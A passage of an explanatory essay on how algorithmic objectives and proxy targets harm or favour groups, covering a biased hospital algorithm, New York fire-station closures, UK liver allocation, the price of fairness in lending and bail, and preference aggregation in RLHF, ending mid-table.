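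People can't regain control just by withholding their own data. Suppose an insurer persuades volunteers to share their health records, with a technical guarantee that nobody can tell who took part. The insurer can still learn which publicly visible traits predict a disease and refuse cover to everyone with those traits, including people who shared nothing. Kasy concludes that rules about data have to be collective. Leaving a social network is also difficult while everyone else is still on it. Kasy blames the companies, which could let users contact people on rival networks, as phone companies do.

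Kasy does not expect ethical engineers to solve the problem, because a firm's need for profit limits what its staff can do. Change has to come from people who can affect those profits, such as workers who can strike, customers who can boycott, and legislators and judges. In the longer term, Kasy wants the people affected by a system to share control of its objective. Kasy thinks this would serve their interests better, and values self-determination for its own sake. In an interview with the Stone Center (2025), Kasy proposed that the law first require organisations to disclose what their systems maximise. Randomly selected citizens' councils could then debate the objective and perhaps make binding changes, although whether such councils have much influence is an empirical question.

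Sharing control doesn't settle what the objective should be. If the residents of districts A and B vote on where to station their ambulance, and A has nine times as many voters, it will probably go to A. Callers in B will still wait 25 minutes, even though B's residents could vote. To protect them, the voters would have to accept a limit or give B's waits extra weight, so people would still need to debate the other three positions under democratic control.

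### Competition and public agencies

A defender of markets could reply that private firms also control the resources needed to make umbrellas, and nobody asks for a citizens' council to oversee them. Customers refuse to buy bad umbrellas, so a firm has to make what customers want if it is to profit.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) formalises this argument for AI. Some weighted average of the providers' goals has to come close to the user's goals, but no single provider has to share them. Suppose one company's investment adviser is biased towards risky funds and another's is equally biased towards cautious ones. A user who consults both can offset the biases. But if both companies earn a commission on every trade, both advisers will recommend too many trades, and no average of the two removes that bias. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends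 the analysis to many users with different goals, and finds that the guarantee requires stronger conditions if providers can't tailor their models to each user.

These results are about users, but an algorithm often makes decisions about people who don't use it. When a company buys hiring software, the rejected applicant isn't the customer. If turning away parents is profitable, competition gives every employer a reason to do it. People on a free social network aren't the customers either, because advertisers pay for it. Competition is therefore a good reply for products that people choose and pay for themselves and can easily stop using, but a much weaker one when somebody else buys the system.

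Profit can't be the whole explanation for bad objectives, because public agencies choose narrow ones too. Oregon's health commission had no shareholders and surveyed the public, but its first formula ranked some minor treatments above life-saving ones. Kasy accepts that state agencies can have the same problem, and gives the example of an immigration agency that maximises deportations. These cases fit the claim that control matters, but they suggest that moving a system from private to public ownership may not improve its objective.

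Tao (2026), in *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk*, a review of Kasy's book, argues that what a system learns may differ from its stated objective. A model trained to predict exam results might rely on a hidden proxy, so even a council that chose a good objective could get bad decisions. In the interview, Kasy dismisses stories about AI escaping human control on the grounds that a human always picks the number it maximises, but on Tao's account picking the number may not be enough to determine what the system does. Tao also worries that AI-generated propaganda and fake media could damage the public debate on which democratic control depends.

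### Telling interests from mistakes

If most harmful objectives are mistakes, better measurement should fix them, and who is in charge matters less. Kasy's 2024 review of algorithmic bias describes several real mistakes. An algorithm may treat police records as a measure of crime and so reproduce the biases of the police. A bank may learn only from people who received loans and misjudge applicants unlike them. Correcting these errors can help the decision-maker as well as the people it misjudges.

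One useful test is therefore what the owner would lose by correcting the problem. If a fault also hurts the owner, who repairs it soon after finding out, it was probably a mistake. If the owner knows that an objective harms other people but keeps it until a court or a strike forces a change, control is the better explanation.

Investigators could also check who benefits from the faults. If the faults were random accidents, equally likely to help or hurt the company, the chance that at least 17 out of 20 would help it is about 1 in 780. But a company is likely to notice and repair the faults that cost it money first, so those that remain will mostly favour the company even if they all began as accidents. Both explanations would then be partly right, because the faults would start as mistakes and the company's control would determine which ones lasted. To separate the two, investigators would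 have to count the faults present when each system was launched, or compare how long the faults that helped the company lasted with how long the others did.

Better evidence would come from cases where control changes but information does not. As an example of an owner's values entering a model, Kasy cites Grok, a chatbot controlled by Elon Musk that he says regularly produced far-right and antisemitic posts. A training error could produce similar posts, so this case doesn't distinguish the two explanations. A clearer case would be a company whose workers gain seats on the board and then change the objective of its scheduling software, although nobody has learned anything new about the software's effects. An auditor could estimate the implied weights before and after the change and see whether the workers' weight had risen.

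## When the target is not the thing that is wanted

Organisations often can't measure what they care about, so they give their systems a proxy target, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. A hospital may use health spending in place of health need, and a fire department may use the speed of its engines in place of safety from fire. If the results are unjust, a better proxy may solve the problem, but not if the organisation's goal would harm the same people even when measured well.

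When places are limited, each person a new proxy adds displaces someone the old one would have selected. That alone doesn't show that the two sides disagree about goals. As with other faults, the useful test is what the owner would lose by correcting the old proxy. If the owner would lose nothing they had good reason to want, the old proxy was an error.

### Health spending in place of health need

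Many American hospitals run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that a large academic hospital used to select patients for one of these programmes. The study compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict what each patient would cost the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

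At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. Yet the algorithm predicted costs well for both groups, and in the top 5% of scores Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. Because Black patients cost about $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, a more accurate prediction of costs would still have reproduced the gap in health. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including difficulty reaching care, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

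The study's best-known result comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No hospital could achieve this just by changing the target, because the simulation used illnesses that the researchers could see only afterwards. To test what changing the target would do, the researchers trained three new algorithms on the same kind of data and looked at the 3% of patients each one scored highest.

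| Target | Share of all costs captured | Share of avoidable costs captured | Share of active chronic conditions captured | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Avoidable costs, those from emergency visits and hospital stays, matter most to a hospital that wants to save money, because these programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies and increase spending on routine care. A hospital that cared only about saving money should therefore train its algorithm on avoidable costs, which would also raise the Black share of the group by half. Training it on chronic conditions instead would nearly double the Black share, and the group's share of avoidable costs would be only half a percentage point lower than under the original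 target.

Doctors corrected little of the problem. The patients they enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that filled the same number of places at random among patients with similar scores.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed it. By one measure, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758, and the researchers and the manufacturer agreed to keep working on the problem. Within days of publication, New York State regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary sold the algorithm, to stop using it unless the company could show that it did not discriminate. In 2024 the federal health department issued a rule requiring hospitals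 and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in such tools.

### Response times and New York's fire stations

Fire alarms in New York City rose from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, while the fire department's resources hardly grew. Mayor John Lindsay's administration hired the RAND Corporation, known for its military research, to help several city agencies. *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) describes the fire project, on which Kolesar worked. The analysts rode with fire crews, timed the engines and modelled where the city should station its fire companies, each of which is a crew with an engine or a ladder truck.

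They judged the department mainly by its response times. In 1975 they explained that they presumed faster responses would save lives and property, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown" (quoted by Thomson, 2012, a critic of New York's later closures).

One of their most useful findings was a simple rule for estimating journeys:

average distance ∝ √(area ÷ number of available companies)

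Quadrupling the number of companies therefore halves the average distance. When the city needed savings, the analysts looked for areas with fast responses, where it could close a company and still keep response times at least as short as in other areas with the same level of hazard.

An invented example shows why this approach can take companies from places with many fires. Two districts cover nine square miles each. The busy one has nine companies and 900 fires a year, and the quiet one has four companies and 100 fires. For simplicity, let the average distance in miles equal the square root of the number of square miles per company.

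| | Average distance, busy district | Average distance, quiet district | Total miles to all fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| No closure | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1,050 |
| Close one company in the busy district | 1.06 | 1.50 | 1,105 |
| Close one company in the quiet district | 1.00 | 1.73 | 1,073 |

A planner who wants journeys to fires to be as equal as possible across the districts closes a company in the busy one, where engines still arrive sooner than in the quiet one, while a planner who wants the shortest average journey closes one in the quiet district. Both use distance as the proxy, so a better proxy wouldn't settle their disagreement. Green and Kolesar describe a model that Kenneth Rider published in 1976, which let fire chiefs choose the balance between a short citywide average and equal times across regions.

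RAND compared only areas of similar hazard, which should have given the busy district some protection. But a busy district's companies are more likely to be out when the next alarm comes in. According to a 1974 RAND report, about half the companies in the Bronx were typically unavailable at 8 o'clock on a summer evening. By the square-root rule, that makes the average journey about 41% longer than it would be with every company at its station. The rule can allow for unavailable companies, but Green and Kolesar describe the response times in the model behind many of the later closures as "static".

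In November 1972 the city disbanded six of its 375 fire companies and moved seven others, according to RAND's *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*. RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) confirms that the city based the changes partly on RAND's analysis. More closures followed as the city ran out of money. Green and Kolesar count 24 company locations closed by 1978, with 10 companies permanently disbanded. Deborah and Roderick Wallace, long-standing critics of the closures, count 35 companies cut between 1972 and 1975 and find that most had served areas with many fires.

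Wolfe gives a different impression in *"The Fires..." by Joe Flood*, a partisan rebuttal of Flood's book, which blames the fire chief John O'Hagan. By Wolfe's count, the Bronx gained ten companies and lost five between 1965 and 1977, while Manhattan gained two and lost nine. But the totals include the expansion of the late 1960s, which offsets some of the later cuts. The dispute centres on 12 backup companies that had relieved overworked crews. Wolfe accepts that the city disbanded seven of them in 1972 and 1974 (three in the Bronx, two in Brooklyn and two in Manhattan), but argues that it only moved the other five within their boroughs.

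People disagree even more about the harm. Wallace and Wallace (2017), in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, argue that the cuts set off an epidemic of building fires in poor neighbourhoods. Wolfe replies that deaths fell from 310 in 1970 to 245 in 1975, the year fires peaked, and that deaths per structural fire were slightly lower after 1972 than before. The rate of deaths per fire can't refute the Wallaces, because if the cuts caused more fires, total deaths could rise even if the rate stayed the same.

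The historian Bench Ansfield gives a better reason for doubt. His book *Born in Flames* (2025) blames landlords who burned their buildings for the insurance money. The Bronx lost about 100,000 homes to arson and abandonment between 1970 and 1981. But according to *The Burning of the Bronx*, a review of the book in Metropolitics, the fires hardly touched public housing and spared thousands of homes that the city took over from landlords who owed taxes. The same fire department served all these buildings, so slower engines can't explain why the privately owned ones burned. The closures could still have let each fire spread further, and nobody has convincingly separated that effect from the others.

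Response time was at least a reasonable proxy. RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977) used data from 115,000 structural fires between 1968 and 1970, and found that fires were generally more likely to be serious on arrival when the first company had further to travel. The study appeared after most of the closures, but the fires it covered happened before any of them, so the department could have checked its proxy against real damage earlier.

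### A five-year limit on the value of a liver

Until 2018, British transplant centres received livers according to where the donor had died, and each centre mostly chose the patient with the greatest need. The United Kingdom then began to offer many livers nationally according to a Transplant Benefit Score. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes the simulation behind the change. It compared allocation by need, by expected survival after a transplant, and by how much longer a patient was expected to live with a transplant than without one. In the simulation, the third method reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life.

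NHSBT, the public body that runs the scheme, defines the score as

score = expected survival over five years with this liver − expected survival over five years on the waiting list

The liver score uses 7 facts about the donor and 21 about the patient. It estimates the benefit of a transplant by comparing the patient's prospects with and without one. This is an important advantage over the hospital algorithm, which relied on the assumption that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most.

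But it counts nothing that happens after five years. Suppose Leah is 25 and Martin is 62, and both need the same liver.

| | Leah | Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Years lived in the next five, without a transplant | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Years lived in the next five, with a transplant | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Score | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Total years gained over a lifetime | 30 | 12 |

Martin gets the liver because he is likely to die sooner without it. Leah could gain far more, but the score counts at most five years of life for any patient, and nearly all of her gain comes after that cut-off.

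*Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) found that the scheme redirected livers from younger to older patients. Death rates became equal across the age range, and fewer people died on the waiting list in the short term. That is an achievement, and someone who thinks every patient should have the same chance of surviving the wait could prefer this scheme to one that saves more years of life. Leah may also get a different liver later, whereas Martin may not live long enough to get one. But this reassures her only if patients like Martin don't keep joining the list ahead of her.

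A longer horizon would not always favour the youngest patients. In *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation*, a transplant added 4.93 years for patients aged 18 to 29, 6.43 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.30 for those aged 50 to 69 and 3.67 for those aged 70 or over. However, this study also counted survival only up to a fixed time, which tends to understate the gains of people who could live for decades.

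Critics have also questioned the predictions. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a 2023 letter in The Lancet, reported results that made little medical sense and called for more transparency. NHSBT has worked on re-estimating how much each characteristic affects survival. Its analysts tested different baseline registration years and found inconsistent trends, both among cancer patients and between them and other patients. New estimates can correct a wrong prediction about Leah's next five years, but NHSBT's papers on the update still define the score by five-year survival, so her sixth year would still not be counted.

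### How optimisation drains what it leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that an incomplete objective can do unlimited damage under certain conditions. In their model, a person gives a task to a machine. The state of the world, s, is a list of L attributes, such as the speed and safety of a bus service. The person's utility, U(s), is continuous and increases with every attribute. The use of resources, C(s), also increases with every attribute and must satisfy C(s) ≤ 0. Once the resources run out, getting more of one attribute means accepting less of another. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest level it can reach.

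The machine's proxy includes only some of the attributes, and the machine raises that proxy as high as it can. If it settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the state could not be final.

The floor may be tolerable. The main theorem adds the condition that, for any chosen level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact. Roughly, changing the world too far in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable. Then, for any level of utility, however low, there is a floor low enough that full optimisation leaves the person at or below that level. This is true for any proxy that omits at least one attribute. The converse also holds, so without compactness the guarantee fails.

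A bus company with two goods, punctuality p and maintenance m, satisfies these conditions. Zero is the normal level of each, and limited resources mean that p + m ≤ 0. The harm to passengers is 2^(−p) + 2^(−m), so each point lost doubles the harm from that source, and utility is the negative of this harm. The company sets its scheduling software to maximise punctuality and leaves maintenance out of the objective.

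| Punctuality | Maintenance | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 4.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | −2 | 4.25 |
| 5 | −5 | About 32 |
| 10 | −10 | About 1,024 |

The software helps at first, because the buses start out late and unusually well maintained. After the second row, each gain in punctuality does passengers more harm than good, but the proxy keeps rising. If the law stops maintenance from falling below −2, the software stops at the third row and passengers end up no worse off than they began. If the floor is −10, they end up with about 240 times as much harm.

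Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The machine could leave the omitted attributes alone, but a company that had to keep maintenance at 2 would have no resources left to improve punctuality. Or the person could check the results regularly and change the proxy to include whatever matters most at the time. The company would then let the software improve punctuality to the level in the second row and stop it there. The second remedy works if the software wastes nothing and doesn't change things faster than people can react.

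The model has only one person, who values everything the proxy leaves out and so has a reason to correct it. But if another firm will own the buses by the time they break down, the company could see maintenance fall and keep the same proxy. The same mathematics would apply, but the company would be leaving maintenance out deliberately rather than by mistake.

The theorem also assumes that the machine keeps optimising its target. That assumption fits several rounds of fire-station closures better than it fits the hospital algorithm, which ranked patients badly but did not worsen their health each time it ran.

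### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, doubt that better proxies are enough. They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict individuals' futures and make decisions about them, for example by predicting which defendants will reoffend. They argue that a recurring set of flaws undermines the usual claims that these systems are accurate, fair and efficient. The 2023 draft therefore called the systems presumptively illegitimate, so that each should be treated as illegitimate unless its developer can explain how it avoids the flaws. The version published in 2024 argues that they fail on their own terms.

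One flaw is that the target can differ from the goal, as arrests differ from crimes. Another is that a good prediction may not identify the best action. Suppose a patient called Rosa has a 60% chance of an emergency admission, which a nursing programme would cut to 55%, and Sam has a 30% chance, which it would cut to 10%. An algorithm that ranks patients by risk puts Rosa first, although the programme would reduce Sam's risk by four times as much. Even the chronic conditions that Obermeyer and colleagues used as a target are only a proxy for how much a patient would benefit.

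Their study is also the best evidence that such flaws can be easy to fix. The manufacturer removed most of the measured bias by changing the target while keeping the same data and training process. However, the researchers could diagnose the problem only because they had the algorithm's predictions, its inputs and detailed medical records, and outsiders rarely get all three.

A defender can also ask what would replace the algorithm. Rejecting algorithms by default keeps the old methods in place without holding them to the same burden of proof. Doctors who could overrule the hospital algorithm hardly changed who got help. Before 2018, a British patient's chance of getting a liver depended partly on which centre was nearest to the donor. These comparisons weaken a general presumption against prediction, but they don't excuse a developer who never compares a system with the method it would replace.

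*Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) is more constructive. It treats introducing such a system as an intervention, and proposes that developers study what happens to people once an organisation starts using it, as well as how accurate it is. In the hospital example, they would measure how much the programme helps patients like Rosa and Sam. This is a better standard than accuracy or a blanket presumption, but someone still has to decide which effects count. The liver score is already meant to measure the effect of a transplant, and people can still reasonably disagree about whether that effect should include Leah's sixth year.

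### Which cases were errors

The hospital algorithm's target was a mistake. A different target would have served the hospital's patients and its budget better, and the manufacturer started to correct the problem soon after learning of it. A company that wanted to find the patients with the largest total bills would have had a reason to keep the old target, but this programme existed to manage illness and prevent emergencies.

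The liver score's horizon is mainly a choice. It ignores most of the years a young patient could gain, which looks like an error if the only goal is to maximise years of life. But a longer horizon would deny livers to some older patients who would die soon without a transplant, and it might end the equal death rates that the present scheme achieved. NHSBT has to decide how much a year in the distant future should count against a death this year, because survival data can't settle that question. It should explain its decision openly to patients instead of leaving it inside a formula.

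New York's closures involved both an error and deliberate choices. Failing to check response times against actual fire damage was an error, and correcting it would have helped the department protect lives and property. The size of the cuts, the preference for equal response times and the refusal to consider some alternatives were choices. RAND found that the city kept the same number of companies on duty around the clock even though fires peaked in the evening. It proposed staffing plans that matched demand more closely, but the firefighters' union defeated all of them.

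The city also repeated the pattern long after critics had described it. It closed six companies in 2003 and proposed to close 20 more in 2011, using average response times as one of its criteria. Thomson found that 21 of the 26 were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls. In neighbourhoods with many serious fires, 22% of residents lived in poverty, compared with 14% elsewhere. After thirty years of public argument about average response times, the city's continued use of them is hard to explain as a mistake.

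## How much total gain a fairer division costs

Even when everyone accepts the target, a fairer division can reduce the total. Suppose a health authority has £6 million to treat patients in a town and on an island, each with 600 people waiting. Treatment costs £5,000 a patient in the town and £10,000 on the island. The authority can treat at most 900 people, by treating all 600 townspeople and 300 islanders. If it treats equal numbers from each place, it can afford only 400 from each, or 800 in all, which is 11% fewer.

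### The worst case for two parties and for many

That percentage is the price of fairness:

price of fairness = (best possible total − total under the fairer division) ÷ best possible total

*The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011) works out the most total gain that can be lost under two fairness rules. Max-min fairness is another name for the maximin rule, which here gives the island and the town 400 treatments each. Proportional fairness selects the division where the percentage gains from any change would add up to no more than the percentage losses. In this example, that is the division with the highest total, so no gain is lost. Moving £100,000 from the town to the island would treat 10 more islanders and 20 fewer townspeople, a gain of 3.3% against a loss of 3.3%, so the authority has no reason to move the money.

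For n parties, the ceilings are

proportional fairness: price ≤ 1 − (2√n − 1)/n

max-min fairness: price ≤ 1 − 4n/(n + 1)²

| Parties | Proportional fairness | Max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 11% |
| 4 | 25% | 36% |
| 10 | 47% | 67% |
| 100 | 81% | 96% |

The town and the island therefore show the largest loss that max-min fairness can cause with two parties. If the same £6 million has to cover two such towns and two such islands, the best total is 1,200 treatments, all in the towns. Proportional fairness spends £1.5 million in each place and treats 900 people, a loss of 25%. Max-min fairness treats 200 people in each place, or 800 in all, a loss of 33%. The loss rises because the best total leaves out everyone who is expensive to treat, and there are now more of them to include.

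These ceilings apply when benefits are measured on a common scale, nobody's benefit is negative, and the authority can mix plans, for instance by splitting its budget. Each party must also reach the same maximum if it gets everything it can use, as each place here can reach 600 treatments. If the maximums differ, a fairer division can lose more of the total gain.

The ambulance example does not meet these conditions. Moving the ambulance midway to protect district B raises the mean wait by 20%, from 7.0 to 8.4 minutes. This doesn't contradict the 11% ceiling, because the ceiling applies to benefits and a wait is a burden. If we turn waits into benefits by scoring each caller as 30 minus the minutes they wait, as in the earlier comparison of welfare rules, the mean score falls from 23.0 to 21.6, a loss of 6%. If we subtract the wait from 60 instead, the loss is less than 3%, although every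 caller waits exactly as long as before. A planner would do better to report how many minutes each district gains or loses.

### Why bail and public programmes gave different answers

A ceiling describes the worst case, and fairness may reduce the total gain much less in real decisions. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* estimated the reduction in practice using records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The researchers trained a model to predict who would commit a violent crime within two years, then compared rules that each detain 30% of defendants before trial. One rule detains those with the highest predicted risk, and the others do the same as far as a fairness requirement allows.

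| Requirement | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Detainees whom the safety-only rule would release |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates for Black and white defendants | 9% | 17% |
| Equal detention rates among those who would not commit a violent crime | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among those with similar numbers of past convictions | 4% | 10% |

Ignoring fairness also does harm. The safety-only rule detains 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detains 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

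Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) reached a much more encouraging conclusion in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They studied four ways of directing scarce help: mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail in Kansas, housing inspections in San Jose, support for 10,000 students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador, and advice for 1,000 American classroom projects at risk of missing their funding goals. The first three came from work with government agencies, and the fourth was a hypothetical programme based on public data.

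The researchers measured fairness by recall, the share of people in need whom a programme reaches. Before any correction, the Kansas models' recall was 40% to 100% higher for white people who would return to jail than for Black people who would. The researchers set separate cut-offs for each group to equalise recall on past data, then tested them on later data. The gap almost disappeared. In all four settings, precision, the share of those selected who were at risk, changed by no more than 1 percentage point.

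Part of the disagreement comes from measuring the loss in different units. Suppose that, under the safety-only rule, a county detains 300 of 1,000 defendants, and 70 of the 700 it releases commit a violent crime. A 9% increase means about 6 more violent offenders among those released and 6 fewer among the 300 detained, which lowers precision by about 2 percentage points. The 4% increase lowers it by slightly less than 1 point. Rodolfa and colleagues would call that negligible, though the victims of those crimes would disagree. Similarly, 1 percentage point of the El Salvador list is 100 students.

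The number of places may explain some of the remaining difference. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that when a programme can help only a few people, those just above and just below the cut-off are all at high risk, so swapping them loses few correct selections. If everyone near the cut-off has a risk between 50% and 55%, replacing 50 people on a list of 500 loses at most 2.5 correct selections on average, or 0.5% of the list. The El Salvador programme had places for about 3% of students, whereas the bail rules detained 30% of defendants. In the invented court above, equalising detention rates replaces 51 detainees with people whose risk averages about 12 points lower.

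They also suggest that fairness reduces total gain more when a model predicts much better for one group than for another. Both explanations are plausible, but neither study tested them on the other's data. When the researchers varied the length of the Kansas list, precision hardly differed between the fair and unadjusted models at any length they tried, so this test doesn't directly support the first explanation.

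The definitions of fairness also differed. Equal recall still lets a programme select more people from a group with greater need. Equal detention rates do not allow for any difference in risk between groups, and this requirement reduced the total gain more than the other two bail requirements did. An agency handing out a small number of places should therefore try separate cut-offs, where the law permits them, before assuming that fairness will greatly reduce the total gain. A court should be prepared for the possibility that the loss may be large.

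### Which compromises are worth considering

Crime and precision measure how well a system achieves the decision-maker's goal, not how much a decision subject loses by going to jail or missing out on help. In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) therefore model decision-makers and decision subjects separately and add a social planner, an imagined regulator who judges how benefits are spread across groups. They plot each possible rule by its value to the decision-maker and its score from the planner. The rules worth considering lie on the Pareto frontier, where improving either figure worsens the other.

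The trade-off between total gain and fairness depends heavily on what the planner wants. Using German credit data, Gupta and colleagues found that a lender with separate cut-offs for each group could keep about 98% of its maximum profit while doing nearly as well as possible for the worst-off group. Removing all inequality between the groups left it with less than 75%. Given a choice between benefits of 10 and 6 for two groups and benefits of 5 and 5, a planner who cares about the worst-off group would choose the first, but one who cares only about equality would choose the second, so a lender pursuing equality may have to make profitable customers worse off.

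A rule that balances accuracy and equal error rates well may balance profit and borrowers' welfare badly. In the German data, the rules that scored best on the usual predictive measures covered only a small part of the possible range of profit and welfare, and were often worse than rules chosen directly for profit and welfare. An organisation that looks only at predictive measures may conclude that fairness requires a large sacrifice because it has never considered the options that require less.

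Some rules on the frontier are hard to defend to the people they affect. *Fairness vs Performance* shows that the best rule may set a maximum chance of success as well as a minimum. Suppose a lender profits from anyone with at least a 70% chance of repaying. Group 1 has ten applicants at 95% and ten at 75%, and group 2 has ten at 75%. If the law requires borrowers in both groups to repay at the same rate, the lender can keep lending to group 2 only by turning away the ten safest applicants in group 1. As with the earlier law that equalised the average output of hires, the lender and the people it turns away lose out and nobody gains. Even the best rule available under a fairness measure can therefore be a good reason to choose another measure.

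Gupta and colleagues found that lotteries could do better than ordinary minimum cut-offs when the goal was equality. *Fairness vs Performance* allows every possible rule and finds that the frontier needs no lotteries. The results are compatible, because a rule with both a minimum and a maximum can achieve outcomes that a minimum alone can't. But a rejected applicant might find it easier to accept losing a lottery than being refused because they were too likely to repay.

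### When today's decision changes tomorrow's applicants

A loan can also change the borrower's credit risk. Repaying lowers it and defaulting raises it, so a lender's choices this year affect who applies next year.

This can increase the total gain lost to a fairness rule over time. Suppose repaying a loan adds 75 points to a credit score and defaulting takes away 150. An applicant with a 50% chance of repaying would lose 37.5 points on average by taking the loan. If a lender makes many such loans to meet a rule requiring equal acceptance rates, the lender loses money now and the group the rule was meant to help becomes less creditworthy. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) cites a 2018 result by Liu and colleagues that applying such rules repeatedly can widen the gap between groups, sometimes by more than maximising profit would.

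But a lender can also refuse people who would have become good customers if they had been given a loan. If a default costs five times what a repaid loan earns, a lender concerned only with the next loan refuses anyone with less than an 83% chance of repaying. On the same credit-score figures, applicants gain points on average if their chance of repaying is above 67%. The lender therefore refuses applicants between 67% and 83%, even though they could expect to benefit from a loan.

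Nadia, for example, has an 80% chance of repaying a loan. If a repaid loan earns the lender £1 and a default loses £5, lending to her loses an average of 20p. But if she repays, her chance of repaying the next loan rises to 90%, and that loan earns an average of 40p. If she defaults, the lender refuses her next time and loses nothing more. Before the first loan is made, the second is therefore worth an average of 0.8 × 40p = 32p, which more than covers the 20p loss on the first.

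Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, a lender chooses a weight between 0, which counts only its own losses, and 1, which counts only fairness. Suppose fairness means helping the worst-off group, and lending to people in that group at the break-even point leaves them cheaper for the lender to serve, on average, than refusing them would. Then, compared with a weight at or near zero, some larger weight will later be at least as good for both the lender and the worst-off group, and better for one of them.

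The test used 500,000 simulated applicants based on American credit scores. Repaying added 75 points, defaulting took away 150 and being refused took away 50. Every fairness weight below about 0.19 was a poor choice in this sense. At that weight, the cut-off for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 580, while the cut-off for white applicants stayed the same. When repaying added 150 points instead, the cut-off for Black applicants fell to 550.

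The result was different when fairness meant closing the gap between the groups. This definition raised the cut-off for white applicants, who made up 88% of the population, from about 600 to 700. The lender lost more from refusing them than it gained from accepting more Black applicants, and its later losses were lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

These comparisons count only what happens after the first loans have changed people's scores. They leave out the 20p the lender loses on Nadia's first loan, so they do not show that the lender gains overall. A lender that did not care about fairness might also lend to Nadia if it planned ahead, in which case the mistake in refusing her would be short-sightedness. And if she takes her improved credit score to a rival, the first lender bears the 20p loss while the rival earns the 40p.

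If a lender maximises accuracy instead of profit, its results can appear to improve because its customers are worse off. Refusing someone who would have repaid counts as an error, but if a bad loan ruins that person's credit, refusing them next time is more likely to count as correct. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated a case in which scores could fall but never rise. Lending to more Black applicants later made the system more accurate, even though their average chance of repaying had fallen.

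Jabbari and Wang consider many rounds of lending instead of one, and call a policy fair if it keeps the gap between two groups' average credit scores below a set limit. In a single round, the price of fairness can approach 100% even when the groups are almost identical. For example, suppose two groups each have 100 people who are all likely to default, except for one good borrower in group A. Lending to that person would raise A's average score further above B's. If the limit doesn't allow any increase in the gap, it rules out the only profitable loan. The price of fairness is then 100% because the lender loses its whole profit, even though that profit would have come from just one loan.

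Over many rounds, the share of total profit lost to a fairer division can fall close to zero. The lender invests in people whose scores it expects to rise, including some who lose it money at first, and earns more from them later. If this costs £10 at the start and the best policy earns £5 a round, the loss is 20% of total profit after 10 rounds and 2% after 100.

The proofs need strong assumptions. In one version, the people the lender invests in hardly ever fail. In the other, the lender makes each person many loans before their score changes. In a simulation of a million people over 100 rounds that relaxed one of these assumptions, the investment policy still narrowed the gap and earned more than one that maximised immediate profit. However, a lender can collect the later gains only if it can afford the early losses.

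### One AI model for people who disagree

Developers of AI chatbots often train a single model for users who want different things. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which they will prefer. The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The standard reward model gives an answer the same score for every user.

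To see how this can override a minority, suppose 60% of users mildly prefer answer X and 40% strongly prefer answer Y. Researchers commonly assume that people choose according to the formula

chance of choosing X over Y = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(value of X − value of Y)))

where β measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. With β = 10, the results are as follows.

| Users | Value of X | Value of Y | How often they choose X |
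|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (60%) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 95% |
| Minority (40%) | 0.0 | 0.9 | Less than 0.1% |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.42 | 57% |

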